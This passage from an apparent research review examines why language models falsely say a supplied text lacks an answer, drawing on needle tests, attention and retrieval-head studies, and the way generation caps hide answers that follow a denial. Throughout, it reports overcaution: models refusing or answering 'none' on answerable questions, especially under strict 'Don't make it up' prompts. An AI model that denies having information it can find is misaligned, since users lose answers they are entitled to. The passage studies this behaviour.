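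Du and Hu's models answered when the internal signal indicated that a question was unanswerable. A false denial could be the reverse, with the model declining to answer a question that its internal state indicates is answerable. Their results make this mismatch more plausible but do not demonstrate it. Du and Hu make their main claims only about mathematics and code, and they warn against extending those claims to questions about a passage that lacks the answer.

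### Instructions that allow "none"

A prompt can produce the same caution without any training. Many companies that build on language models instruct them not to make things up, and two studies measured how such instructions affect a model's ability to report facts that are in the text.

In *Not All Needles Are Found*, Ebrahimzadeh and Salili (2026) inserted facts into Honoré de Balzac's *La Comédie humaine*, a cycle of novels of about two million tokens that they shortened to various lengths. They invented the facts so that models could not know them from training. Each model answered 30-question quizzes under two prompts. The standard prompt allowed clear inferences from the story. The strict prompt was the same but added an instruction to answer "Not mentioned in the text or story" where appropriate, a ban on going beyond the text, and the words "Don't make it up".

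The table shows the percentage of directly stated facts that each model reported correctly, first averaged over all text lengths and then with the longest text the model accepts.

| Model | Standard, all lengths | Strict, all lengths | Standard, longest text | Strict, longest text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-flash | 98.4 | 98.0 | 99.0 | 97.0 |
| ChatGPT-5-mini | 96.4 | 90.3 | 89.0 | 72.0 |
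| Claude-4.5-haiku | 78.7 | 78.8 | 68.0 | 67.0 |
| Deepseek-v3.2-chat | 99.4 | 98.7 | 99.0 | 97.0 |

Only ChatGPT-5-mini scored much lower under the strict prompt. With its longest text, 272,000 tokens, its score fell 17 points on stated facts and 20 points, from 88 to 68 percent, on questions that required an inference. The texts and questions were the same under both prompts, so the extra wording must have caused the drop. Ebrahimzadeh and Salili attribute it to refusals, though their grader recorded only whether each answer was right or wrong.

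The instruction also raised ChatGPT-5-mini's score for avoiding fabrication from 74.1 to 89.8 percent. But a model that refused every question would score 100 on this measure, and Ebrahimzadeh and Salili suspect that part of the gain comes from refusing more often. Deepseek's score rose from 86.7 to 91.2 percent while its reporting of stated facts fell by less than a point, so a model can become more cautious without leaving out many more stated facts. The researchers chose these models because businesses use them in bulk, and the strongest models may respond differently.

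In *One ruler to measure them all*, Kim, Russell and colleagues (2025) adapted Hsieh and colleagues' long-context tasks to 26 languages. In the simplest task, a book contains one line that gives a "special magic number" for a certain word, and the model has to report the number. The researchers measured the effect of adding one sentence to the prompt, which tells the model to answer "none" if no such number exists, although in this task one always does.

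At 128,000 tokens, accuracy was 32 percent lower with this sentence in the prompt than without it. The paper's text describes this drop as an average over models, but the graph's title mentions only o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, tested in English.

Several models answered "none" when the number was in the text, and o3-mini did so most often. More reasoning did not prevent its errors, since it wrote much more before its wrong answers than before its right ones. Input length does not fully explain the errors either, because across all the needle tasks at 128,000 tokens, o3-mini scored 67 percent in English but 92 percent in Polish.

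Kim and colleagues suggest that the sentence makes models overcautious. They also suspect that developers had trained many of the models on needle tests without a "none" option. If so, practice would partly explain the high scores on ordinary needle tests, and the unfamiliar version of the task would partly explain the drop.

Both studies used answer formats that left models little room to deny and then answer. Ebrahimzadeh and Salili asked for one answer per line and no commentary, and Kim and colleagues asked for a list of numbers between two markers. Some replies to Kim and colleagues' harder needle tasks still contained both numbers and "none", especially when the question asked for several values. These may be short refusal-then-answer replies, but Kim and colleagues do not report whether the numbers were correct or whether "none" came first.

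### Weak attention to the text

In the cases so far, there is good reason to think the model could have given the answer under a different prompt or with a different start to its reply. A model can also deny having the information because it failed to retrieve the sentence. Wang, Bai and colleagues (2024) found in *On the Loss of Context-awareness in General Instruction Fine-tuning* that ordinary chat formatting can contribute to such failures.

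The needle test covered eight open models, each in a base version and an instruction-tuned version, and used the Dolores Park sentence as the needle. The tuned versions were tested both with and without the chat template's markers. The score was the share of the needle's keywords that appeared in the first 100 tokens of output.

Most models were worse at retrieving the sentence after instruction tuning than before it. Without the chat template, the tuned models recovered, and some did better than their base versions. Something about the chat format was therefore interfering with an ability that instruction tuning had not destroyed.

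Wang and colleagues then examined attention as the model computes the first token of its answer, where an opening denial would begin. With the template in place, every model gave a smaller share of its attention to the user's text and a larger share to the tokens in the assistant's turn. The researchers looked in particular at the attention component in a middle layer that normally gives the most weight to the user's text.

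They next tried to reverse the shift in two Llama 2 chat models by scaling down the attention to everything except the user's text. In the 13-billion-parameter model, recall was 92.1 percent with the template, 93.8 percent with the adjusted attention and 95.8 percent without the template. The adjustment recovered a little under half of the recall lost with the template. The 7-billion-parameter model had little room to improve, since its recall was already 99.2 percent with the template.

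Reduced attention therefore seems to be only part of the cause, and it does not always do harm. Llama 3 and Gemma 2 found the needle every time in texts under 4,000 tokens, even though their attention to the user's text had also fallen. The adjustment slightly lowered the Llama 2 models' scores on a test that requires arithmetic with facts from a passage.

Wang and colleagues trace the habit to the examples used in instruction tuning. The model can answer many of them from what it already knows, so it learns that it often doesn't need the user's text. Examples that depend on a supplied text were rare in the public datasets they examined.

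The study shows that a chat format can weaken a model's access to a text, but it did not count denials. Its score records only missing keywords, so it does not distinguish a denial from a wrong answer or from a quotation that appears after the hundredth token. The prompts also appear to have included the first words of the assistant's turn, which would have made an opening denial less likely. That weak access leads to denial is therefore an inference, though a natural one. If little information from the sentence reaches the computation of the first token, the model is in much the same position as if the text had no answer, and it has been trained to say so in that case.

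### When a correct answer can still follow

A simple rule helps compare these explanations. Suppose that, just before the first token, the model has evidence $e$ that the text answers the question, and it opens with a denial whenever $e$ is below a threshold $b$. No one has shown that models follow this rule exactly, but it separates two situations that produce the same opening sentence.

Training against unsupported claims and instructions such as "Don't make it up" make a model require stronger evidence before it makes a claim. They don't change the evidence available to the model, so it can still use that evidence to answer correctly later in the reply. This explanation is consistent with Claude 2.1's jump to 98 percent and with the 17 points that ChatGPT-5-mini lost because of a change of instructions.

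Weak attention lowers the evidence instead. If attention stays weak, the reply should end with the denial or continue with something wrong or irrelevant, because the model has nothing to quote. A correct answer would then have to be a lucky guess, which is unlikely for a detail as specific as sandwiches in Dolores Park.

The internal signals that cause a denial may or may not also interfere with the answer. If the default circuit in Claude 3.5 Haiku is just slow to switch off, the fact remains available and can follow the denial. If a false "unknown" signal also reduces attention to a name, as in Gemma 2, it both causes the denial and makes a correct answer less likely.

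A high threshold for answering explains the opening denial and allows for a later answer, but it does not explain why the answer follows. Claude 2.1 often gave only the denial. A correct quotation later in the reply also does not prove that the model could retrieve the sentence from the start. The model computes its attention afresh for every token, so the sentence may have had little influence on the first word of the reply and much more on the thirtieth.

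## How the answer can follow the denial

The planted sentence may influence the thirtieth word of a reply more than the first because the words in between help the model find it. A denial often repeats part of the question, and the repeated words can match words in the source text. The model may then copy whatever follows the match. This lookup account combines findings from separate studies of copying, wording and attention. The account as a whole is an inference, because none of those studies tested the whole sequence in a reply that opened with a denial.

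### From the denial to the quotation

Suppose the reply to the Dolores Park question begins, "Unfortunately, the essays do not give a definite answer about the best thing to do in San Francisco." The last eight words of this denial also appear in the planted sentence.

A model connects such repetitions through attention. Each layer contains several attention components, called heads, which work in parallel. For the current token, a head computes a list of numbers called a query, and it has a similar list, called a key, for every earlier token. The weight on earlier token $j$ is

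$$w_j=\frac{\exp(u\cdot k_j/\sqrt{m})}{\sum_i \exp(u\cdot k_i/\sqrt{m})}$$

where $u$ is the query, $k_j$ is the key of token $j$ and $m$ is the length of the lists. The better a key matches the query, the more information from its token enters the computation of the next word.

When the model writes "San Francisco" in its denial, those words produce new attention queries. In some heads, these queries match the same words in the sentence planted in the essays, so information from that sentence reaches the next few words of the reply. This makes a continuation such as "However, one passage does mention the city" more likely.

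The model then starts to quote the planted sentence, beginning with "The best thing to do in San Francisco is". Certain attention heads put most of their weight on the word that came next in the essays. The model copies that word, which produces the query for the following one, and the copying continues through the words about the sandwich and the park.

The user's question already contained "San Francisco", so the model could have made the match before it wrote anything. Restating the words might still help, because the question ends in a question mark, while the restated phrase ends where the answer begins in the essays. Writing also gives the model another pass through its layers. If the model locates the sentence only in a late layer while computing the first word, few layers remain to use it, but every word it writes is fed back in at the first layer.

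### The heads that copy

In *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality* (2024), Wu, Wang and colleagues identified the attention heads that do the copying. They ran needle tests and, for each token the model copied, recorded which heads put their greatest weight on that same token in the planted sentence. A head that did this for nine tokens of a ten-token sentence scored 0.9. Over about 600 tests per model, only 3 to 6 percent of heads averaged more than 0.1, the cutoff for a retrieval head. Chat models had largely the same retrieval heads as their base models, so chat training had not replaced this mechanism.

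To test whether the retrieval heads matter, the researchers masked them, or switched them off. With the top 50 masked, about 5 percent of all heads, every model's needle score fell below 50. Masking random heads had a much smaller effect. When the planted sentence was the one about Dolores Park and some of the retrieval heads were masked, the model's answer included the sandwich but left out the park. With all of them masked, it recommended the Golden Gate Bridge.

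The masked models gave incomplete answers, made things up or quoted the wrong passage, but Wu and colleagues do not describe them falsely denying that the text had an answer. Losing the ability to copy therefore does not seem to be enough to cause a denial. A model probably also needs training in how to abstain.

The masking results also show that models use these heads in the middle of a reply. Masking one chat model's retrieval heads lowered its scores considerably when it wrote out its reasoning before answering, because it missed details in the prompt. The masking made little difference on the same question sets when the model gave only an answer. A model can evidently retrieve information from the prompt after it has begun to write, as the lookup account requires.

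To study what makes these heads respond, Ma, Wang and colleagues (*HeadMem*, November 2026) ran a long text through a model without any question, then ran the question through it without the text, and compared the resulting queries and keys. In Llama 3.1 8B, they selected the 16 heads, out of 1,024, whose queries put the most weight on the answer. When a word of the question also occurred in the text, these heads put 8.99 percent of that word's attention on the token right after the match, compared with 0.38 percent for other heads and 0.05 percent expected by chance. In Qwen2.5, the selected heads mostly put the weight on the matching word itself.

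Masking the 16 heads cut Llama's score on questions about long texts from 82.5 to 54.4. Masking 16 random heads from the same layers typically left it at 79.3. This is good evidence for the matching step, although Ma and colleagues studied the words of questions, not words in a model's own reply. The heads receive both as input tokens, so the same matching should be possible for either.

One task in the study suggests why words written later in a reply could help the model find information. The text gave a variable a value, then set a second variable equal to the first, and so on through five statements. The heads used the question's words to find the first statement but never found all five. When the researchers put all five into the extract that the model read, its score for texts of 128,000 tokens rose from 35.8 to 98.8. The question did not contain the names needed to find the later statements.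 A model that wrote down each statement as it found it would have those names in its reply and could use them to find the next one.

The heads seem to respond to some related words as well as identical ones, so a denial that paraphrases the question might also help. Ma and colleagues conclude that the heads miss evidence that shares no token with the question, but in their results the heads outperformed ordinary word matching on NoLiMa, a test in which the question and the planted sentence are linked only by meaning. With texts of 8,000 tokens, the model scored 34.8 percent using extracts chosen by the heads and 9.0 percent using extracts chosen by word matching.

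The set of active heads changes quickly. In *Retrieval Heads are Dynamic*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2026) recorded which heads copied each token of a planted sentence. In Llama 3.1 8B, about 13 heads were active at a time, but 238 were active at some point. Of the heads active at either of two neighbouring tokens, only about 28 percent were active at both.

Lin and colleagues also found that the model's internal state partly predicts which heads will be active next. The strongest correlation was 0.966 for the current token, 0.931 for the next and 0.915 for the one after that. The state therefore contains some information about a lookup a few tokens before it happens. These correlations don't show whether the state at the word "Unfortunately" already predicts a lookup thirty tokens later. If it did, that would suggest that the model was already likely to quote the sentence when it began the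 denial.

### Facts that depend on the wording

The words just before an answer can determine whether a model produces it. Jang, Kim and Lee showed this in *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It* (October 2026), using invented countries and capitals. They trained two copies of a small model, Pythia-410M, on the same set of facts. One copy saw those facts only as statements ("The capital of A is B"), and the other also saw them as questions, commands and other forms. Both copies then learned the same new facts, all written as statements.

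Afterwards, both copies could correctly complete "The capital of X is", with accuracies of 0.995 and 0.997. Neither had seen the form "- Capital of X:" in training. When given that form, the copy that had seen only statements never produced the right capital, while the other had an accuracy of 0.977. The statements-only copy had learned the facts but could not produce them after this wording.

Jang and colleagues traced the failure to the model's internal state just before the answer. Using neutral prompts that did not mention capitals, they computed the difference between the states for prompts ending in "is" and prompts ending in a colon. Adding this single difference to the state raised exact generation of the capitals from 0.000 to 0.921. Replacing the state for the successful wording with the state for the failing one lowered accuracy from 0.997 to 0.023.

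The end of the request mattered far more than the rest. Changing the final colon to "is" recovered most of the capitals, while putting 30 tokens of unrelated text before the request did not change which wordings worked. This suggests that in the Dolores Park reply, the words "The best thing to do in San Francisco is" could let the model retrieve an answer that the question did not, even with a denial a few words earlier.

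But Jang and colleagues studied facts the models learned in training, not facts in a text supplied by the user. Their models were small and had no chat training, and none of the prompts contained a denial. They caution that larger models and instruction tuning may change the effect. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, a somewhat larger model, accuracy on the difficult wording was already 0.603 before they changed anything.

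### Does restating the question help?

Studies of repetition give mixed results. In *Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs*, Leviathan, Kalman and Matias (2025) gave models every prompt twice in a row. In one task, models had to find the 25th name in a list of 50. Repetition raised the accuracy of Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite from 21.33 to 97.33 percent, while padding the prompt to the same length with full stops did not help.

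The likely reason is that a token can draw only on earlier tokens. The model reads the first copy of the list before it reaches the question, so only its reading of the second copy can take the question into account. A denial doesn't let the model reread the essays in this way, because it repeats a few words of the question and none of the essays.

The benefit seems to disappear when only the question is repeated. *Asking Again and Again* (Shaier, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2024) tested five models on three sets of reading questions, with the question included in the prompt one, three or five times. Accuracy sometimes rose by up to 6 percentage points, but no difference was statistically significant. This counts against the idea that repeating the question's words is enough to help a model retrieve the answer. However, some of the tests had little room for improvement. GPT-4o-mini answered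 99 percent of one set correctly with the question given only once.

Both studies repeated text in the prompt, but in *Echoes as Anchors*, Hao, Li and colleagues (2026) changed the model's own writing. They cut off wrong solutions to school mathematics problems halfway and let the model continue either directly or after the inserted words "now I need to look back at the question again:". The insertion raised the share of correct answers from 15.85 to 26.22 percent in one reasoning model and from 21.34 to 29.27 percent in another. In a base model, the share stayed at 10.56 percent.

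A short phrase inserted partway through a reply can therefore lead to a correct answer after a bad start. But the phrase was compared only with inserting nothing, so any remark that interrupted the faulty solution might have worked. After a denial, a sentence such as "However, one passage does mention the city" could have a similar effect. In that case, the helpful part would be that sentence rather than the denial, and the model would still have to produce it without help.

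### "Know but don't tell"

A model's internal state can contain the location of an answer even while its reply denies that the answer exists. Lu, Gao and colleagues called this "know but don't tell" in *Insights into LLM Long-Context Failures* (2024). In one task, they gave models a list of 100 pairs of random codes and asked for the partner of one code. In another, they gave the models 30 documents and a question that one of the documents answered.

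For every layer, the researchers trained a simple classifier to identify the position of the right pair or document from the model's numbers at the last token of the prompt. On the list of codes, the best layer's classifier was almost always right, including when the model gave a wrong answer or suggested that the information was not there. On the documents, too, the best classifier was right more often than the model.

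The location can therefore be available when a denial begins, so a model could plausibly recover the answer a sentence later. The layer at which the location becomes readable may also matter. The models answered less accurately for documents whose position became readable only in later layers, which fits the idea that the information can arrive too late to affect the first word.

Lu and colleagues acknowledge that representing an answer's location is not the same as having the answer. A classifier that outputs "pair 57" does not show whether the model could copy the code in pair 57. A trained classifier can also pick out information that the model never uses. The study compared the classifiers with the models' answers, and did not examine whether a correct answer followed a denial in the same reply.

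### Other ways to reach the right answer

The model may have been able to answer from the start, and the denial may be only a learned opening phrase. The Claude 2.1 result favours this explanation, because Anthropic's answer prefix did not mention San Francisco, so the model found the sentence without first restating the question. A default of declining, like the circuit in Claude 3.5 Haiku, could also produce this kind of denial.

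*Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026) gives an example with a fact from memory. A model correctly answered "lignite" when asked for a type of coal that is brown and fibrous. When "Do you know the answer?" came before the same question, it said it did not know. The denial evidently depended on the wording, since the model could name the coal. This is a single example, and the paper also describes the opposite case, in which the model admitted it did not know when asked directly and invented an answer to the other version.

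A tester could distinguish this account from the lookup account by starting the model's answer with one of two denials. One would repeat the question's words ("The essays do not give the best thing to do in San Francisco."), and the other would not ("The essays do not say."). If the repeated words serve as a lookup key, the right answer should follow the first denial more often. If the model already had the answer before the denial, the choice of denial should make little difference.

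A correct answer can also be a guess. A guess among $N$ equally likely answers is right once in $N$ attempts on average, so about half of yes-or-no guesses are correct. The Dolores Park answer is much harder to guess, as the masked model's suggestion of the Golden Gate Bridge shows. The tester can find out whether the model is guessing by changing the planted sentence to recommend something arbitrary, such as repairing an umbrella in a launderette. Only a model that looks up the answer will then mention the umbrella.

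Third, the answer may come from the model's memory. The Dolores Park sentence has been public since 2023 and appears in many papers and test programs, so newer models were probably trained on it. Such a model could fail to find the sentence in the essays, say so, and then recall it from training. Wu and colleagues guarded against this by checking that their models could not answer the questions without the text.

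A model can recall more facts if it writes more words first, even meaningless ones. In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) replaced the hidden reasoning of Gemini 2.5 Flash with "Let me think." repeated to the same length. Its accuracy on a set of short factual questions rose to 26.2 percent, from 20.6 percent without reasoning. A single "Let me think." helped less, so the extra computation seems to have contributed. Lists of related facts helped more than meaningless text of similar length. A denial is short, so it would add little computation, but it may mention something that helps the model recall the answer.

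A supplied text can also keep a model from using what it remembers. *Don't Pick a Winner* (2026) took questions that two models answered correctly without any text, then added a "broken" context and told the models that they could use their own knowledge. One model then abstained on 31.4 percent of the questions and the other on 26.0 percent. When the models first wrote down what they knew as separate notes, accuracy rose from 66.2 to 79.1 percent for one and from 68.3 to 74.7 percent for the other. A model could do something similar within one reply by denying that the text has the answer and then writing down what it remembers.

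Removing the planted sentence would show whether the answer comes from memory. If the model still recommends a sandwich in Dolores Park, it cannot have copied the recommendation from the essays. Replacing the sentence with the umbrella version tests the same thing, because a model that relies on memory would keep recommending the sandwich.

### How a denial can prevent the answer

A denial can also make a correct answer less likely. Language models learn from text in which most sentences agree with the ones before them. After "the essays do not say", an apology, an offer of further help or the end of the reply is a more natural continuation than a quotation that contradicts the denial. This may be why Claude 2.1 often stopped at the denial, and why the replies in *Refusal Is Not Scored* that opened with a refusal contained no answer.

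Hao and colleagues measured how strongly the opening of a reply affects what comes later. Their reasoning models usually began by restating the problem. The researchers calculated the probability of the rest of each solution with and without this opening. With it, each later token was on average about 3.1 times as probable in correct solutions and 3.6 times as probable in wrong ones, so the opening supported wrong solutions at least as strongly as correct ones. Some increase was inevitable because the models had written these solutions after the opening.

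Wrong final answers are also more common when the earlier reasoning contains false statements. Gekhman and colleagues checked the factual statements that Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote before answering. On one set of questions, the final answer was right in 41.4 percent of cases when all those statements were correct, and in 26.4 percent when at least one was false. On another set, the figures were 71.1 and 32.2 percent. Hard questions could cause both the false statements and the wrong answers, but a smaller gap remained when the researchers compared different attempts at the same question.

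This supports the idea that a false denial could lead a model away from the answer. The evidence is indirect because the model was recalling facts from memory and the false statements were about the subject of the question, not about whether a text contained the answer.

Text between the question and the answer can also interfere with copying, even if none of it is false. Whitecross and Rahimi (2026), in *RecaLLM*, gave models a long table of numbered entries, each paired with a random ten-character code. The prompt either stated the number to look up or gave a mathematics problem that the model had to solve to get the number.

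The researchers then made the second version easier. When the model had solved the problem, they stopped it as it began to look for the entry and wrote the correct number and the exact beginning of the entry into its reply, so that it only had to copy the code. The table shows the percentage of correct codes, averaged over texts of 4,000 to 32,000 tokens.

| Model | Direct lookup | Lookup after reasoning | After reasoning, with the start of the entry supplied |
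|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 80.6 | 27.1 | 40.7 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 67.1 | 33.0 | 37.7 |
| Qwen3 8B, thinking off | 82.2 | 47.6 | 53.2 |
| Qwen3 8B, thinking on | 72.9 | 53.4 | 52.5 |

Of the findings on retrieval, this one comes closest to testing the last step of the lookup account, and it is evidence against the account. The models had a perfect key in the reply, directly before the answer, and still often failed to copy what followed that key in the prompt. In one example, Qwen3 invented a code for entry 2880 and repeated it after the researchers supplied the start of the entry.

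Whitecross and Rahimi suspect that the reasoning distracts the model by filling the reply with similar-looking material. Llama wrote about 1,260 more tokens in the reasoning version than in the direct one, and Qwen3 with thinking off wrote about 240 more. A denial takes perhaps 20 or 30 tokens. It is also easier to tell an ordinary sentence about a park from essays about startups than to tell one random code from hundreds of others. A short denial may therefore do little harm to copying, but a long apology or explanation of why the text has no answer could do more.

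Whitecross and Rahimi address this by making retrieval an explicit step. They trained models to write a special marker when they need something from the prompt. From that marker until a closing one, the software allows only tokens that continue an exact passage from earlier in the text. For example, after "The best thing to do in San Francisco is", the model could continue only with words that follow that phrase somewhere in the text, or stop. On the validation version of the reasoning task, the trained Qwen2.5 model scored 97.6 percent on shorter texts, up from 23.0 percent.

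Such a model could still open with a denial, because the restriction applies only between the markers. It could also copy the wrong text, even the denial itself, because the searchable text includes the reply so far. The method guarantees that a quotation is exact, but not that the model will start one.

Repeating the question may help a model while denying the answer hinders it, and an ordinary denial does both at once. To separate the two effects, a tester could compare a denial $d$ with a neutral opening $n$ of the same length that repeats the same words, such as "The user would like to know the best thing to do in San Francisco." With $q$ for the prompt and $p(a \mid \cdot)$ for the probability that the correct answer $a$ appears in the rest of the reply, the quantity of interest is

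$$\frac{p(a \mid q, d)}{p(a \mid q, n)}.$$

A ratio below 1 would mean that the denial itself makes the answer less likely, while a ratio near 1 would mean that the model is about as likely to give the answer after a denial as after a neutral opening.

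## How a limit on reply length hides the answer

The scorer may never receive the answer a model would give after its denial. Evaluation software cuts off a reply at the generation cap, even in the middle of a sentence. The model normally has no information about the cap, so it does not shorten its denial to leave room for the answer.

A cap of about 25 tokens would cut off the Dolores Park reply after "Unfortunately, the essays do not give a definite answer about the best thing to do in San Francisco. However, one passage". A scorer that searches for "Dolores Park" would mark this wrong, and a person would read it as an abstention followed by a few stray words. A cap of 20 tokens would remove those words too.

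### Where the answer ends

Let $T$ be the position of the last token of the correct answer in the reply that the model would write without a cap. If that reply never gives the correct answer, $T$ is infinite. With a cap of $L$ tokens and a scorer that accepts the answer anywhere in the reply, the recorded accuracy over $N$ questions is

$$\text{accuracy}(L)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}[T_i\le L]$$

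where $\mathbf{1}[T_i\le L]$ is 1 if the answer to question $i$ ends within the cap and 0 if it does not.

An opening denial raises $T$, usually by more than its own length. The direct reply "Eat a sandwich and sit in Dolores Park" completes the answer at about token 10. In the refusal-then-answer version, the denial takes about 20 tokens, "However, one passage does mention the city" takes about 10, and the start of the quotation, "The best thing to do in San Francisco is", takes about 10 more. The answer comes next and is complete at about token 50. These counts are rough because models divide text into tokens differently.

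This delay can change which of two models scores higher. Suppose an evaluator asks two models the same 100 questions. Model A answers 60 correctly without a denial, by token 15. It answers another 30 correctly after a denial, by token 70, and misses 10. Model B never opens with a denial. It answers 75 correctly by token 15 and misses 25.

| Generation cap | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 32 tokens | 60 | 75 |
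| 128 tokens | 90 | 75 |

Raising the limit on reply length from 32 to 128 tokens turns model A's 15-point deficit against model B into a 15-point lead. At 32 tokens, three quarters of model A's failures are replies that the software cut off before the answer, and the score does not distinguish these from the 10 questions that the model actually missed.

The lower score is still useful for some purposes. If an application shows users only the first 32 tokens, model B is the better choice. But an evaluator who uses the score to judge which model finds more answers in the text would choose the wrong one.

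A limit on reply length can cut off an answer that follows a denial. This can lower a model's score by at most the share of questions it answers correctly after a denial, which is 30 points for model A. If a model rarely opens with a denial, even a very low limit has little effect on its score, as long as its direct answers fit.

The truncation rate, the share of replies that reach the cap, does not measure this loss exactly, because a reply loses a point to the cap only if its correct answer would have come after the cap. A model may give the answer at token 15 and then continue until the cap, which raises the truncation rate but not the number of lost points. A model that says it doesn't have the answer and stops before the cap scores zero without being truncated.

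### How much a cap can change a score

Verma measured the effect of the cap by running Qwen3-8B, an open model with eight billion parameters, on 1,319 school mathematics problems from the GSM8K test, changing only the cap between runs.

| Cap (tokens) | Accuracy (%) | Truncation rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.08 | 100.0 |
| 16 | 1.36 | 100.0 |
| 64 | 2.27 | 100.0 |
| 128 | 4.85 | 99.1 |
| 256 | 51.55 | 59.2 |
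| 512 | 92.04 | 3.0 |
| 1,024 | 93.18 | 0.2 |

With a cap of 8 tokens, accuracy was 0.08 percent, or one correct reply. Almost all the improvement came between 128 and 512 tokens. The model usually wrote out its calculation before the final number, and its replies averaged about 290 tokens when it had enough room. A cap of 256 therefore cut many of them off shortly before the end.

These replies ended in the middle of a calculation, not after a denial. The sweep therefore shows how large the effect of a cap can be, but not how many answers a cap cuts off after a denial. In both cases the cap hides the answer because the model writes something else first, but a denial delays the answer by tens of tokens and a calculation by hundreds.

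In the row for 256 tokens, only 40.8 percent of the replies ended before the cap, yet 51.55 percent scored as correct. At least a tenth of all the replies must have reached the cap after giving the right answer, so the truncation rate and the loss differ.

Caps on reply length have also reversed model rankings in practice. Guedes de Souza and Panisson (2026) tested four open models at seven caps from 64 to 4,096 tokens in *Who Thinks Best Depends on How Long You Let Them*. On GSM8K with a 256-token cap, LLaMA-3.3 70B scored 62.4 percent and GPT-OSS 20B scored 48.6 percent. With a 4,096-token cap, GPT-OSS led with 94.9 percent, Qwen-3 32B followed with 91.7 percent, and LLaMA-3.3 was no longer in the top two.

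Some of these reversals come from differences in how long the models write, and others remain after accounting for length. To separate the two, Guedes de Souza and Panisson compared the models only on questions where all four had finished. GPT-OSS still led on the 1,264 such GSM8K problems, by 95.9 to 93.2 percent. On MATH-500, a set of harder problems, GPT-OSS led at 4,096 tokens when every question counted because it finished more often, but Qwen-3 led on the questions that all four models had finished.

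Guedes de Souza and Panisson acknowledge that this comparison has a weakness, because the questions a model finishes tend to be the easier ones. If a model also denies more often on hard questions, dropping its cut-off replies would leave an easier set and make the model look better than it is.

### When reasoning uses up the cap

In many evaluations, a reasoning model's working text and its visible reply count towards the same cap. If $r$ is the length of the working text and $v$ is the position in the visible reply where the correct answer ends, then

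$$T=r+v.$$

In the Dolores Park reply, a denial raises $v$ from about 10 to about 50. The working text can add hundreds or thousands of tokens to $T$, so a cap with plenty of room for a denial may be reached before the visible reply begins, leaving the scorer with neither the denial nor the answer.

When Verma ran Qwen3-8B with its reasoning mode on and a cap of 256 tokens, the working text used up the whole cap in every reply, so every visible answer was empty. Accuracy was 8.4 percent, presumably because the scorer sometimes found the right number in the unfinished working text. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a companion book, traces this error to evaluators' common habit of copying a cap from a setup for models that do not reason, where it was large enough.

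In *The Coupling Tax*, Nie, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared the same model with reasoning on and off under equal token limits. With a limit of 512 tokens, Qwen3-8B scored 93.1 percent on GSM8K with reasoning off and 56.9 percent with it on. Its replies averaged 152 tokens with reasoning off and 460 with it on, and 62.6 percent of the replies with reasoning on did not finish.

They split the second score into two parts. If $F$ is the share of replies that finish under the cap, then

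$$\text{accuracy}=F\,a_{\text{finished}}+(1-F)\,a_{\text{cut}}$$

where $a_{\text{finished}}$ and $a_{\text{cut}}$ are the accuracies of the finished and the cut-off replies. Here, 37.4 percent finished, with an accuracy of 99.0 percent. The rest scored 31.8 percent, because the scorer took a number from the unfinished text where it could. The sum is $0.374\times 0.990+0.626\times 0.318=0.569$, the observed score. The low total therefore comes mostly from replies that never finished, although the finished replies probably also had easier questions.

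A limit on reply length can lower a stronger model's score more than a weaker model's. With reasoning on and the same 512-token cap, the larger Qwen3.5-27B finished only 0.7 percent of its replies and scored 18.4 percent, against 95.5 percent with reasoning off. It writes longer reasoning, so the cap cuts off more of its answers. For Qwen3-8B, the two modes scored the same only when the cap reached 2,048 tokens.

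Often the model had already done much of the work when the software stopped it. Nie and colleagues gave the unfinished reasoning to a second run of the model, with reasoning turned off and a separate token allowance for the answer. Compared with a similar procedure without the second run, this raised MATH-500 scores by 12.2 points when the reasoning had a cap of 2,048 tokens and by 2.2 points when the cap was 4,096. But *Broken Chains* (2026) suggests that incomplete reasoning can mislead some models. On competition mathematics problems, Gemini scored 67 percent with no reasoning and 17 percent with reasoning that the researchers had cut short.

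The same fault can leave a study outside mathematics with little to analyse. *Same question, different history* (2026) audited how language models answer questions about history. Under a fixed cap on reply length, the reasoning model glm-5.1 gave a complete answer in only about 23 percent of cases, and another reasoning model, minimax-m2.7, did so in about 80 percent. After the researchers switched off reasoning in both models and raised the cap for minimax-m2.7, glm-5.1's share rose to about 95 percent and minimax-m2.7's to about 99 percent. The settings had therefore caused most of glm-5.1's missing answers.

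Long prompts may make this worse. The prompt doesn't count towards the cap, but *The Copy Ceiling* (2026) argues that a longer or noisier prompt leads to a longer working text. In its tests, 42 of 234 first attempts (17.9 percent) produced empty replies. When the researchers allowed 4,096 tokens, with one retry at 8,192, they lost between 1.8 and 5.4 percent of replies to the same questions, depending on the condition.

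If that explanation is right, a cap on reply length that suits a text of 10,000 tokens could be too low for one of 120,000. In a needle test where the evaluator makes the haystack longer step by step, the score would then fall as the text grew, just as it would if the model had become worse at finding the needle.

A very large limit reduces the problem but does not remove it. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) gave eight models up to 32,768 tokens per reply. On MATH-500, fewer than 1 percent of replies reached the limit. On problems from AIME, a harder competition, the four reasoning models reached it in 6.8 to 11.4 percent of their replies. *Same Scores, Different Decisions* (2026), a study of legal documents, used the same limit and reports that every reply cut off there contained working text but no final answer.

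An empty reply of this kind is not a refusal, because the model has told the user nothing. But a simple scorer gives it the same zero as a denial or a wrong answer, and some evaluations code unfinished replies as abstentions.

### When a higher cap does not help

Under the formula for recorded accuracy, raising the cap on a fixed set of replies never lowers the score. It stops helping once the cap exceeds the largest finite $T$, because every remaining failure is then a reply that contains no correct answer.

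Qwen3-8B on GSM8K shows both situations. In a second experiment, Verma raised the cap from 256 to 1,024 tokens on 512 of the problems, which turned 197 wrong results into right ones and made no right results wrong. Raising it again to 4,096 on all 1,319 problems changed seven final answers. One went from right to wrong, and none became right. The average reply grew only from 290.4 to 293.3 tokens, because the model had nearly always finished long before either limit.

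Gao, Khosrowshahi and colleagues (2026) found in *GVS5H* that a higher token limit helped some replies but not others. They gave several models 100 hard programming problems, five times each. One model, Qwen3.8-27B, wrote very long replies, so they let it continue to 250,000 tokens and also scored its replies as if they had stopped at 128,000. Both scores came from the same replies, which rules out chance differences between runs.

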